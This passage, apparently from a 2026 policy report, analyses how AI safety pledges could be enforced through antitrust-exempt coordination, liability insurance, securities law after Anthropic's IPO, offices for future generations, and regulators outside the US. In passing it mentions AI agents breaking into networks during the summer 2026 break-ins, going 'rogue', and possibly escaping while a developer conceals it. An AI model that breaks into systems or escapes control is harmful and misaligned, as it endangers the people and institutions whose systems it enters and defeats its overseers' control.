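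Amodei also wanted developers in democratic countries to agree on limits to the pace of progress, which he acknowledged might be "legally challenging". *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss such limits. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of his proposal within hours.

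The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids American companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are especially hostile to competitors who agree to fix prices or limit what they produce, and a judge might see a joint promise to delay new models as a limit on production. The companies could face criminal fines, and customers could sue for three times their losses.

Such an agreement may be illegal even if its motive is good. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The engineers argued that bidding on price would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings, but the court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. Developers who said that racing makes AI unsafe would be arguing something similar.

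Developers would also struggle to punish a competitor jointly. In the 1930s, American dress designers formed a guild that refused to supply shops selling copies of its members' designs and held its own hearings on who had broken the rules. The Supreme Court ruled against the guild on antitrust grounds in 1941. If several developers and their suppliers refused to do business with a company that broke a safety pledge, they could face the same objection.

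Some steps carry much less antitrust risk. Each company can decide on its own to keep a pledge or delay a model. Competitors can usually develop common safety tests, as long as they don't use the meetings to coordinate prices or release dates. They can also lobby together for a law that slows them all down, because the Sherman Act does not prevent companies from jointly petitioning the government.

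Critics suspect that the request for a waiver is meant to protect the leading companies. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that new companies couldn't afford to comply with the rules Amodei wants. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) says Anthropic is using a familiar strategy to raise competitors' costs, accepting a burden and then asking governments to impose it on everyone else.

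A joint slowdown could preserve the leaders' advantage, as these critics say, but a developer that slows down alone may fall behind. Anthropic gave that reason for dropping its promise to pause. A law would deal with part of the antitrust problem, since officials rather than competitors would set the limits. In his November essay, Amodei asked for a law that would require embedded evaluators and limit how fast AI systems can improve themselves. Neither Congress nor the antitrust agencies appear to have granted an antitrust waiver by December 2026.

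A legal agreement would still be hard to police. The New Indian Express contrasts it with American and Soviet limits on nuclear missiles, which satellites could count. From outside, a data centre training a more powerful model looks the same as one answering users' questions. Competitors would therefore need evaluators inside one another's companies to find a breach before the company responsible benefited from it.

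## Insurers and investors

An insurer can ask to inspect an AI developer's safety practices before selling it a policy, which competitors can rarely do. The insurer also has its own money at stake. If the developer's AI agents break into a hospital's network and the hospital wins damages, the insurer may have to pay them.

### How an insurer enforces a safety practice

When a developer applies for liability insurance, which pays for harm to others, the insurer asks about practices that affect its risk, such as whether staff monitor AI agents during tests. If an answer is bad, it can charge more or refuse to sell the policy. It can also send inspectors while the policy runs, and refuse to pay after an accident if the developer misdescribed its practices.

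Insurers already hold customers to what they say about their computer security. In 2022 Travelers asked a court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an American electronics manufacturer, after a ransomware attack. The manufacturer had said that people needed a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, to log in to its systems. Travelers alleged that the company used this protection only for its firewall. The manufacturer gave up the policy within weeks. An AI developer that exaggerated its monitoring could likewise lose its cover when it needed to make a claim.

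A developer that insurers refuse to cover can also lose sales. Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that large business customers practically require their AI suppliers to have general liability and cyber insurance. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which specialises in insuring AI.

Insurance can also make a company less careful, because the insurer pays part of the cost of any accident. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurance therefore reduces harm only if the insurer's checks on the company prevent more harm than the reduced care causes.

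### Boilers and reactors

In April 1865 the boilers of the Mississippi steamboat *Sultana* exploded and killed more than 1,100 people. The next year, businessmen in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which inspected boilers and insured the ones that passed. A bad inspection could cost the company money, so it hired engineers, studied why boilers failed and pressed its customers to use better ones.

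Insurers raised standards among their customers, but not every boiler owner was insured, and American boilers still exploded hundreds of times a year in the early 1900s. After an explosion at a Massachusetts shoe factory killed 58 people in 1905, the state wrote its own boiler rules. The national engineering society published a code in 1915, with help from insurers' engineers, and many states made it law, which extended the standards to owners without insurance.

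Nuclear power was harder to insure because one accident could cost more than insurers could pay. In 1957 Congress capped the industry's liability at $560 million per accident. Operators had to buy the $60 million of cover that insurers would sell, and the government promised the other $500 million. Congress later replaced most of the public money with a pool that all reactor operators must pay into if any reactor has a serious accident. The total cover is now about $16 billion.

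American Nuclear Insurers, which sells the liability insurance that US nuclear plants must carry, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and bases its prices partly on what the inspectors find. But the legal cap on operators' liability protects them from the largest losses, so critics call it a hidden subsidy. A catastrophe caused by AI would probably resemble a reactor accident more than a boiler explosion, because insurers could not learn from hundreds of smaller accidents first.

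### What a capped policy leaves out

In the earlier example, a developer's models carry a 0.1% yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster, an expected harm of $1 billion a year. If the developer's insurance policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer's expected payout is 0.1% of that, or $1 million a year. The insurer will add its costs and a profit to the premium, but it has no reason to charge for the other 99.9% of the expected harm.

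The safeguard in the earlier example halved this risk for $200 million a year. The table shows how much the safeguard would save the insurer, which is roughly the largest discount the insurer could offer for it.

| Most the policy will pay | Expected payout per year | Saving if the safeguard halves the risk |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| $1 billion | $1 million | $500,000 |
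| $20 billion | $20 million | $10 million |
| $400 billion | $400 million | $200 million |

The discount would offset the cost of the safeguard only if the policy paid up to $400 billion. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of insurance, and that all American property and casualty insurers together have a surplus of about $1.1 trillion.

The developer would still have to pay whatever the insurer didn't, up to the point of bankruptcy. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments in September 2026, so it could lose far more from a disaster than from a higher premium.

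Insurers also depend on their customers having accidents at different times. Suppose an insurer sells $10 million policies to 1,000 businesses, and each business has a 1% chance of making a full claim in a year. The insurer expects to pay $100 million. But if all the businesses use the same AI model and it fails everywhere at once, the insurer owes $10 billion. According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a failure that led to thousands of claims.

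Insurers have few past claims from which to estimate either kind of loss. EconoFact compares this with the early years of cyber insurance, when insurers lacked reliable records and attacks kept changing. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and that insurers still never learned to verify customers' security well enough to improve it. Trout is more hopeful. In case studies, insurers priced rare dangers such as nuclear accidents fairly well once they had thought about them, but did badly with dangers they had not foreseen, such as the terrorist attacks of 2001 and the long business closures of the pandemic.

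Even a perfectly informed liability insurer would ignore harm that its customer could not be made to pay for. If victims of a terrorist attack couldn't prove which AI model had helped the attacker, the developer would owe them nothing and its insurer would have no reason to demand better safeguards. An insurer also loses nothing when a company misses the Seoul deadline for publishing a safety framework.

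### What developers could buy in 2026

Verisk, which writes the standard wording that most American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest one lets an insurer refuse claims arising from generative AI for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. A narrower one leaves physical harm covered.

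Three large insurers, AIG, WR Berkley and Great American, also asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI from their cover. WR Berkley's proposed wording would exclude "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. In October 2026 Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers that such exclusions were a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to look elsewhere for cover. Verisk was by then considering further exclusions for AI agents, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

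These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, but they could put indirect pressure on developers. A hospital that can't insure its use of a model may ask the developer for proof of safety or a promise to cover its losses. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic has already made some promises to cover losses without a limit.

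Frontier developers can buy ordinary business policies and a few specialist ones, but none comes close to covering the size of their risks. Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models pays up to $50 million. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion for copyright infringement, and Semafor reports that it had to pay some of that itself.

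Specialist insurers often test an AI system before they cover it, which is a kind of audit. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company has published a standard, AIUC-1, for companies that sell AI agents. It covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, privacy and wider harm to society, and a company must let outsiders test its agent to earn a certificate. The standard is designed for agents that businesses buy, so it would not show whether a frontier developer had kept its promise to hold back a dangerous model.

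The break-ins of summer 2026 prompted cyber insurers to start adapting their policies to AI agents, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). There is less evidence that the break-ins changed what developers pay for insurance. Anthropic disclosed that insurance for its directors was getting more expensive, but that usually happens when a company sells shares to the public. As of December 2026, no insurer appears to have publicly reported a claim over the Hugging Face attack, or refused to pay one because a developer broke a safety pledge.

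Directors' insurance could help enforce the White House accord. David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, suggested that if a company's internal team reported a safety problem under the accord, an insurer could in some circumstances refuse to cover its directors for what followed. That risk might make directors take such reports more seriously, but it might also lead managers to discourage staff from writing them.

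### Making insurance compulsory

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes rules for AI modelled on those for nuclear power. A frontier developer alone would be liable for a catastrophe that its model caused, even if it had been careful. The law would cap this liability and require the developer to insure against it. Victims could claim without proving negligence, and the insurer would know which company to inspect.

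In the 2025 article, Trout warns that a badly designed requirement could achieve little and contrasts two versions.

| | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few major developers |
| Against what | Many kinds of harm, most of them small | Catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude |
| For how much | About $100 million | Much more |
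| Who can sell the policy | Almost any insurer, including the developer's own subsidiary | A specialist, ideally one that the developers own jointly |

Under the weak version, a company as large as Google could insure itself through a subsidiary, which would have little reason to be strict with its parent. If developers instead jointly owned the insurer, each would have to help pay for the others' disasters. OpenAI, for example, would then have a financial reason to want inspectors inside Anthropic and to admit inspectors itself.

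Trout (2024) suggests in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that the government insure developers against risks too large for any private insurer, and charge each developer a fee based on its risk. Officials would set the fee by surveying experts with a scoring method that rewards honest answers, and would spend the money on safety research. Some people in the industry have asked the government to protect developers from very large claims. Providing that protection for free would weaken developers' reasons to be careful.

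The main objection to compulsory insurance is that nobody knows what it should cost. Trout expects that insurers left to themselves would refuse to cover most of the danger or would charge more than 10% of the policy's limit each year, so a $20 billion policy could cost over $2 billion a year. Anthropic could afford that, but a smaller developer might not be able to. If the price mainly reflected the insurer's ignorance, it would also hardly fall when a developer improved its safeguards.

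An insurer with a monopoly might also oppose higher standards. In a negligence case, a court often compares what a company did with what its competitors do, so the insurer could pay less if the whole industry stayed careless. Making developers liable however careful they were would remove that incentive. Legislators might treat insurance as a reason not to regulate, although Trout says it is no substitute for regulation. Trout's employer would probably gain customers from an insurance requirement, but it did not fund the 2025 article.

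A cheaper first step would be to collect better estimates of possible losses. Under a federal terrorism programme, American insurers already calculate what they would lose in imagined attacks. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* proposes the same exercise for AI.

### What a company tells its shareholders

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in a first offering. In June, OpenAI filed confidentially for an offering, but it has since postponed it to the first half of 2027, according to UDN's *傳OpenAI募資受阻 IPO延至明年上半年*.

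A share offering greatly increases a company's legal risk from false safety claims. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue over an important falsehood or omission in the offering document, without having to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Suppose Anthropic had made a false claim about safety tests in its document, and its shares fell from the offer price of $83 to $63 when the truth came out. Buyers of all 980 million shares could together claim up to $19.6 billion. By comparison, California can fine a company at most $1 million for one violation of SB 53.

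Buyers have to show that their shares came from the offering, as the Supreme Court confirmed in a 2023 case about the software company Slack. Anthropic let employees sell some of their shares from the first day, so someone who bought on the stock market may be unable to prove this. Shareholders who sue over a speech or blog post generally have to show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly.

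Companies protect themselves by warning investors about what might go wrong. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its IPO filing to risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also said it could not guarantee that its safeguards would be adequate, and that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. An investor who received those warnings would struggle to claim that the company had hidden the danger.

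But a company can mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, because the company had warned of possible privacy failures without revealing one it had already found. A developer would take a similar risk if it warned that its agents might escape while concealing that some already had.

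On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems, taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe (quoted in full in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had interpreted the filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. If Anthropic later rushed out a model, shareholders could quote Amodei's promise, but they would probably have to show that he hadn't meant it.

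In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle the Securities and Exchange Commission's charge that it had misled investors about the safety of its 737 MAX aircraft. By then two of the aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people. Investors can usually sue only after bad news has lowered the share price, and they have no claim if breaking a safety pledge makes the shares more valuable.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its public purpose against profit. Delaware law gives shareholders in such companies an unusual right to sue directors who fail to do this. If the company is listed, holding $2 million of shares is enough to sue. Judges would give the directors a lot of freedom, but shareholders could sue without waiting for a disaster.

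### Shareholder votes

Shareholders can also propose resolutions, most of which are only advisory. In December 2023 a resolution asking Microsoft to report on AI and misinformation won 21% of the vote. In 2024 resolutions about AI ethics won about 38% at Apple and 43% at Netflix, but none of the three passed. Microsoft published a report on responsible AI in May 2024, but it had promised the White House such a report before its shareholders voted.

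At several developers, other shareholders have almost no chance of outvoting the founders. Alphabet's two founders hold just over half of its votes, and Mark Zuckerberg holds a larger share of Meta's. *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (The Tech Portal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes through a single special share, while a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. Under rules federal regulators adopted in 2020, even a shareholder with $25,000 of shares must hold them for a year before proposing a resolution, so people who bought Anthropic's shares at the listing would have to wait until November 2027.

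### Why investors may prefer speed

Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Of that, $69.8 billion is due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. If the company held back a dangerous model for six months, it would still have to make most of those payments.

OpenAI is under more pressure. Its annualised revenue in November was nearly 20% below its forecast, partly because its latest model, GPT-6.2, had a disappointing launch, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. It has also cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion. It therefore needs a successful new model soon, and its investors have little reason to ask for a delay.

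Public investors don't seem to have been put off by Anthropic's warnings, since its shares rose more than 34% on the first day. The share price is also weak evidence about the very worst outcome because, as thezvi points out, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone.

Pension and index funds have more reason to be cautious, because they own shares in thousands of companies that an AI disaster could damage. Such funds have forced change before, though at a company where no group of founders controlled the votes. In 2021 they helped Engine No. 1, an investment firm with about 0.02% of ExxonMobil's shares, win three seats on the oil company's board after the firm criticised Exxon's climate strategy.

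## Institutions that represent future generations

People who haven't been born yet can't vote, own shares or hire a lawyer, so a minister or company loses little by ignoring them. One remedy is to pay someone to act for them. United Nations University uses the word "guardians" for independent or government-appointed advocates who promote the rights of future generations.

A guardian for future generations is an artificial compliance constituency. Its staff have time to check whether a government is keeping a long-term promise, so it can be well informed. But it has almost no electoral leverage, because the people it represents don't vote. Its influence therefore depends on its legal powers and on whether current voters and legislators care about what it finds.

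### Why governments neglect the distant future

Thomas Hale, a political scientist at Oxford, argues in detail for new institutions in *Long Problems* (2024). He defines a long problem as one whose causes and effects span more than one human generation, and his main example is climate change. His "early action paradox" is that governments can do most about such a problem early on, when few people feel the harm and the evidence is still uncertain. He uses "shadow interests" to mean the interests of people who don't exist yet and so can't take part in today's politics. He also warns of institutional lag, where an institution that suits a problem in its first decade may be out of date by its fourth.

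AI risk partly fits this account, because governments have to act on AI before most people have suffered from it, and rules about it age quickly. But if severe risks arrive within a few years, they won't fit Hale's definition of a long problem. An office for future people addresses only the shadow interests, not the need to act early or the aging of rules.

*Institutions for Future Generations* (2016), a collection edited by the philosophers Iñigo González-Ricoy and Axel Gosseries, contains several more specific designs, including two that don't depend on finding one trustworthy guardian. Simon Caney proposes a package in which governments would have to publish their long-term plans and defend them in parliament on a set day each year. Kristian Skagen Ekeli would let a minority of legislators delay a bill they believed would seriously harm future people.

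### Four bodies and their powers

The bodies that countries have actually set up differ mainly in what they can do when a government ignores them.

| | Dates | Size | Strongest power | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland's Committee for the Future | Temporary from 1993, permanent since 2000 | 17 members of parliament | Advise | Still exists |
| Wales's Future Generations Commissioner | Since 2016 | Roughly £1.5 million a year in its early years | Investigate public bodies and recommend changes | Still exists, with its law due for review |
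| Israel's Commission for Future Generations | 2001–2006 | One commissioner and a small staff | Delay a bill | Parliament let it lapse |
| Hungary's ombudsman for future generations | 2008–2011 as an independent office | About 40 staff | Intervene in court cases | Became part of a general ombudsman's office |

Finland's committee consists of ordinary legislators and rarely handles bills. In each electoral term the government sends parliament a report on the future, and the committee drafts parliament's reply. The committee's clearest effect is that ministers have to set out a long-term view and members of several parties have to respond to it. The Finnish political scientists Vesa Koskimaa and Tapio Raunio studied the committee in 2020 and judged that it had limited direct influence on legislation.

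Wales's Well-being of Future Generations Act 2015 requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. The Future Generations Commissioner can investigate how well a body does so, and the body must publish a response to the commissioner's recommendations.

The best-known case concerns a motorway around Newport that would have cost more than £1 billion. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, argued publicly that it conflicted with the Act. The first minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled it in 2019, citing its cost and the environmental damage. Howe may have influenced him, but so may the environmental groups that had fought the road for years.

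Derek Walker, the current Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, published 50 recommendations in 2025. His office's briefing for new ministers, *Cymru Can* (2026), reports that public bodies had adopted 22% of them and accepted another 30%. It also reports that all 13 of the local boards that coordinate public services were assessing their climate risks, up from about half. These are the office's own figures, and they measure what public bodies have agreed to do more than what has changed for people in Wales.

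*Fit for the Future* (2026), a report by the Equality and Social Justice Committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, found progress slow and mixed, and reported complaints that the Act had no "teeth". The committee considered the commissioner's investigations an effective way to hold public bodies to account, but an accounting rule stops him from carrying over reserves to pay for them. The government he monitors currently controls his budget, and the committee wants ministers to consider having the Senedd appoint and fund him directly. It also wants them to consider letting him start legal challenges.

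Israel put its commission inside parliament. Its only commissioner, Shlomo Shoham, could examine any bill he thought might harm future people and attach his opinion to it. According to FDSD's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017), perhaps his most significant power was the right to enough time to prepare that opinion. A government that needed to pass a budget or a coalition bill by a deadline could not easily wait, so Shoham could bargain over the text. According to NCSDs' *National Commission for Future Generations*, the World Future Council, a campaign group, called this an informal veto.

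Hungary created the strongest of the four bodies. A campaign group called Protect the Future helped draft a bill in 2001, but it failed. Six years later, all five parties in parliament agreed on a law, according to the Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations' *Annual Report 2009*. By then, one of the bill's drafters, László Sólyom, had become president.

The first ombudsman, Sándor Fülöp, took office in 2008. He could investigate complaints, ask authorities to suspend decisions that threatened serious environmental damage, and join lawsuits. His office examined plans for a NATO radar station on Tubes, a protected hill above the city of Pécs. Residents and environmental groups were also fighting the plans, and the station was eventually built elsewhere.

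### Why the stronger offices didn't last

The two bodies that can only criticise and recommend have lasted longest, the Welsh commissioner for ten years and the Finnish committee for more than thirty. Israel's commission and Hungary's ombudsman could block something, but the commission disappeared after five years and the ombudsman lost its independent office after less than four.

Four cases are too few to prove that strong powers shorten an office's life, and each of the two losses has other explanations. When Shoham's term ended in 2006, parliament didn't appoint a successor. Later accounts usually mention the cost and legislators' irritation with an outsider who could delay their bills. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's party won a two-thirds majority in 2010 and wrote a new constitution that merged several specialised ombudsmen into one office from January 2012. The government presented this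 as more efficient, while critics saw it as a way to centralise power. The minorities' ombudsman also lost his separate office, so the government may not have been targeting Fülöp in particular.

Fülöp resigned in 2012 over the change. Parliament still elects an ombudsman for future generations, but as a deputy, according to the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights' *The Role of the Ombudsman*. The deputy generally has to persuade the chief ombudsman to go to court.

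Most comparative research on these bodies uses case studies, because there are too few bodies for useful statistics. In 2018, Natalie Jones, Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan, who were interested in catastrophic risks from technology, compared arrangements in Singapore, Finland, Hungary, Israel, Scotland and Wales. The political scientist Graham Smith has argued that offices for future generations are fragile partly because the public is not involved in their work. He suggests giving randomly chosen citizens a regular role, so that a government that closed an office would have to answer to those citizens as well as the office's staff. No country has yet tested this on an office with strong powers.

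### What a guardian could do with an AI pledge

Even a modest office might have helped with the shared risk thresholds that ministers planned in Seoul and apparently never published. A commissioner with the Welsh commissioner's powers, but covering the whole British government, could have investigated the technology department and the four others to which it referred questions, and published what each had done. The departments would then have had to respond publicly. Lord Bird, a member of the House of Lords, has repeatedly proposed a UK-wide commissioner, but his bills haven't become law.

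The power to delay would be useful when a legislature is about to weaken a safety law, as New York's did with the RAISE Act. A commissioner with Shoham's powers could have demanded time to publish an opinion on the amendment before the vote. Legislators might have passed it anyway, but journalists and campaigners would have had a public document to use against it.

A guardian for future generations with the right to sue would fill a larger gap, because The Midas Project could not sue under SB 53 over GPT-5.3-Codex. Such a guardian could have asked a judge to interpret OpenAI's framework without having to find an injured customer.

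Some courts have let people act for future generations without creating an office. In the *Minors Oposa* case of 1993, the Philippine Supreme Court allowed children to sue over logging on behalf of themselves and unborn generations. Krajnyák (2023), in *The Role and Activity of the Deputy Commissioner for Fundamental Rights*, lists the case among the most prominent of its kind. American federal courts have been much stricter. In *Juliana v. United States*, young people sued the government over climate change, and the courts dismissed the case for lack of standing.

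None of the four bodies was designed to inspect an AI developer. The Welsh commissioner oversees public bodies, and the Finnish and Israeli ones dealt with ministers and legislation. Only Hungary's ombudsman could readily pursue private companies, and he mostly dealt with visible threats such as building works and pollution. A guardian would need technical staff and access to a company's records to find out whether the company had cut short a test for biological weapons knowledge. It could borrow both from a safety institute, but then it would depend on the institute's good relations with developers.

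These bodies are also in the wrong countries. None of the twenty companies that made the Seoul commitments is based in Wales, Finland, Hungary or Israel. The British government made its summit pledges for the whole UK, so the Welsh commissioner would be stretching his role if he judged whether it had kept them. The United States, home to eleven of the companies, appears to have no national office for future generations.

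### What they have said about AI

Guardians have so far treated AI mainly as a question of jobs, skills and public services. The Welsh commissioner includes it in his work on the economy. Khub's *Cymru Can* (2024) describes the commissioner's strategy, which covers the shortage of digital skills and data in Wales and the use of AI in ways that support human rights and fairness.

Finland's committee has studied new technology more systematically. In its publication *Societal transformations 2026*, Björkroth, Linturi and colleagues (2026) used AI to help survey 100 radical technologies that might change society by 2045. The committee had already taken evidence on AI-assisted forecasting in 2021, according to its *Statement of the Committee TuVL 3/2021 vp* (Parliament of Finland, Committee for the Future, 2021). This kind of work could help legislators notice a danger early, but it doesn't show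 whether a particular developer has kept its pledges. As of December 2026, none of the surviving bodies appears to have ruled on a Seoul commitment.

### The UN declaration

World leaders adopted the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) at a summit that September. They promised to take the interests of future people into account in many policies, from migration to education. The declaration doesn't mention AI by name. Its closest promise is to harness "existing, new and emerging technologies and mitigate the associated risks" through effective governance, and a government could claim that almost any AI policy fulfills it. A separate agreement from the same summit, the Global Digital Compact, does cover AI.

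The Secretary-General had proposed a Special Envoy for Future Generations to help governments carry out the declaration. Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, where Hale works, had suggested pairing the envoy with a UN forum where countries could exchange experience. But governments only "took note" of the envoy proposal, wording that did not commit them to anything.

Weeks after the summit, a senior UN official said the appointment would come "in the coming weeks". Tilbury (2026) reports in *Future Generations in Global Governance* that the UN prepared terms of reference and a budget, but in June 2025 the member states' budget committee declined to pay for the post. The UN's page tracking the proposal, *Paragraph 32(a)*, lists the appointment as "temporarily on hold". Tilbury, a former commissioner for future generations in Gibraltar, thinks less visible work may matter as much, such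 as a planned network of officials responsible for future generations across UN agencies.

The General Assembly will review the declaration in its session that begins in September 2028. Campaigners could use the review to ask governments what they have done about risks from AI. By then, more than four years will have passed since the Seoul summit, and developers may have replaced their models several times.

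### The European strategy

The European Commission moved faster than the UN and adopted its first strategy on fairness between generations on 5 March 2026. It already had a commissioner for the subject, Glenn Micallef, who is also responsible for youth, culture and sport.

In its *Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness*, the European Commission promises to check major new policies for their effect on young people, compile an index of fairness between generations, and publish a progress report in early 2028, in time for the UN review. It will also ask the EU's ethics advisers for recommendations on AI and "Fair Digital Futures". Otherwise the strategy treats AI mostly as something that changes education, work and democratic participation. Much of the rest concerns housing, pensions and care, which matter to young and old people who can already vote.

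The EU's intergenerational fairness strategy doesn't create an independent guardian with power to investigate or sue. The Future Generations Initiative, a coalition that had campaigned for a commissioner for future generations, welcomed the strategy with reservations. JESC helps lead the coalition, and its *Intergenerational Fairness Strategy* calls the EU strategy "a cautious first step". For now, the Commission's power over AI developers comes from the EU's AI Act.

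### Can anyone speak for people who don't exist?

Critics of guardians point out that nobody can know what people in 2100 will want. A guardian in 1900 might have pressed for more coal mines to keep later generations warm. Supporters reply that some interests are safe to assume, since nearly everyone wants to survive and stay healthy. The political theorist Dennis Thompson suggests that a trustee should protect future citizens' ability to govern themselves and leave the choice of policies to them. A catastrophe in which people lost control of AI systems would destroy that ability, whatever policies future citizens would have chosen.

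Two honest guardians of future generations might still disagree about whether a company should hold back a particular model. A model that speeds up medical research, for example, could save people born in 2040 as well as people alive now. The guardians would have less to disagree about if they only asked whether a developer had kept its promises, because the answer doesn't depend on what people will want in the future.

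The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed a stranger difficulty in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Large policies affect when people have children and with whom, so they change who is born. Suppose a government breaks an AI pledge in 2027, and a woman born in 2060 grows up in a poorer and less free country as a result. If the government had kept its pledge, her parents might never have met. If her life is still worth living, it is hard to say that the breach made her worse off.

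A guardian can partly avoid this problem by representing whoever is alive in the country in 2060 rather than particular people. That group can be better or worse off even if keeping the pledge would have changed who was in it. Human extinction is harder to handle this way, because if the guardian failed, the people it represented would never exist. Philosophers disagree about whether that would wrong anyone. But extinction would also kill everyone alive at the time, so a government has ample reason to prevent it without settling the question.

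Guardians also face a democratic objection, since future people can't elect, correct or dismiss them. An official can claim that almost any policy serves the unborn, who can't contradict her. In the González-Ricoy and Gosseries collection, Ludvig Beckman and Fredrik Uggla examine whether such an ombudsman is legitimate.

The objection is much weaker against an office that asks questions than against one that makes decisions. Democracies already let unelected auditors inspect ministries, and elected politicians can reject the auditors' recommendations. A guardian who could block the release of a model would need a clearer mandate, such as a law that set out when she could act and allowed appeals to a court. Even then, she would be burdening living people for the benefit of future people, who can't thank or blame her.

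### The wrong remedy for a danger that is already here

An office for future people may be unnecessary if AI threatens people alive now. In the earlier example, a safeguard cost a developer $200 million a year and saved living Americans an expected $500 million. The government should want that safeguard even if it cares nothing about anyone born later. Counting future people would change the decision only if the safeguard cost more than it saved living people. For example, if it cost $800 million a year and also saved later generations an expected $400 million, it would be worth buying only if those later savings were counted.

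In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending far more on preventing catastrophes than governments do, even if it counts only the present generation. Campaigners would also persuade voters more easily with this argument than with an appeal to people in the distant future.

But living people aren't pressing for that safeguard either, because each gains so little from it. A guardian's staff would work on the problem because it was their job, whether or not anyone else did. A well-funded regulator could do the same for people alive now, and would probably know more about AI. The guardian's particular contribution would be to keep asking about a promise after ministers and voters had moved on.

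A guardian for future generations can hold a government to its AI pledges only if the office survives. Fixed terms and direct funding from parliament would make a guardian harder to punish, and a Senedd committee has proposed such funding for the Welsh commissioner. Neither would have saved Hungary's independent office from a government that could rewrite the constitution. A committee of legislators is probably safer, because members of every party have a stake in it. Derek Walker, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, announced that he has asked the Senedd to set up one like Finland's. Such a committee could question ministers about their AI pledges every year, but a guardian with the power to stop the release of a frontier model would also have to survive opposition from companies that spend heavily on elections.

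## Enforcers outside the United States and Britain

Eight of the twenty companies that made the Seoul commitments have their headquarters in France, South Korea, China or the United Arab Emirates. An American attorney general or a British committee has little power over most of them. Whether they keep these commitments depends mainly on officials in their home countries and on the European Union, which can fine any company that sells a powerful enough AI model in Europe.

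| Home | Signatories | Who could act | The most they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Mistral AI | The EU's AI Office | Fine it 3% of worldwide turnover or take a model off the EU market |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | The science ministry | Fine it 30 million won (about $20,000), from 2027 at the earliest |
| China | Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI | The internet regulator and other ministries | Order a service offline |
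| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | Abu Dhabi's rulers | Replace the managers or cut off the money |

As of December 2026, none of these authorities appears to have publicly penalised a company for breaking a Seoul commitment.

### What the European code adds to the pledges

The EU's AI Act legally requires much of what companies promised in Seoul. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations belongs to this group. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the Act is vague about how developers should meet these requirements. The EU therefore published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act.

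Nine of the Seoul signatories, including Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed the code's safety chapter, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Meta refused to sign, and no Korean, Chinese or Emirati company is on the list. The law still applies to companies that don't sign if they sell a large enough model in the EU.

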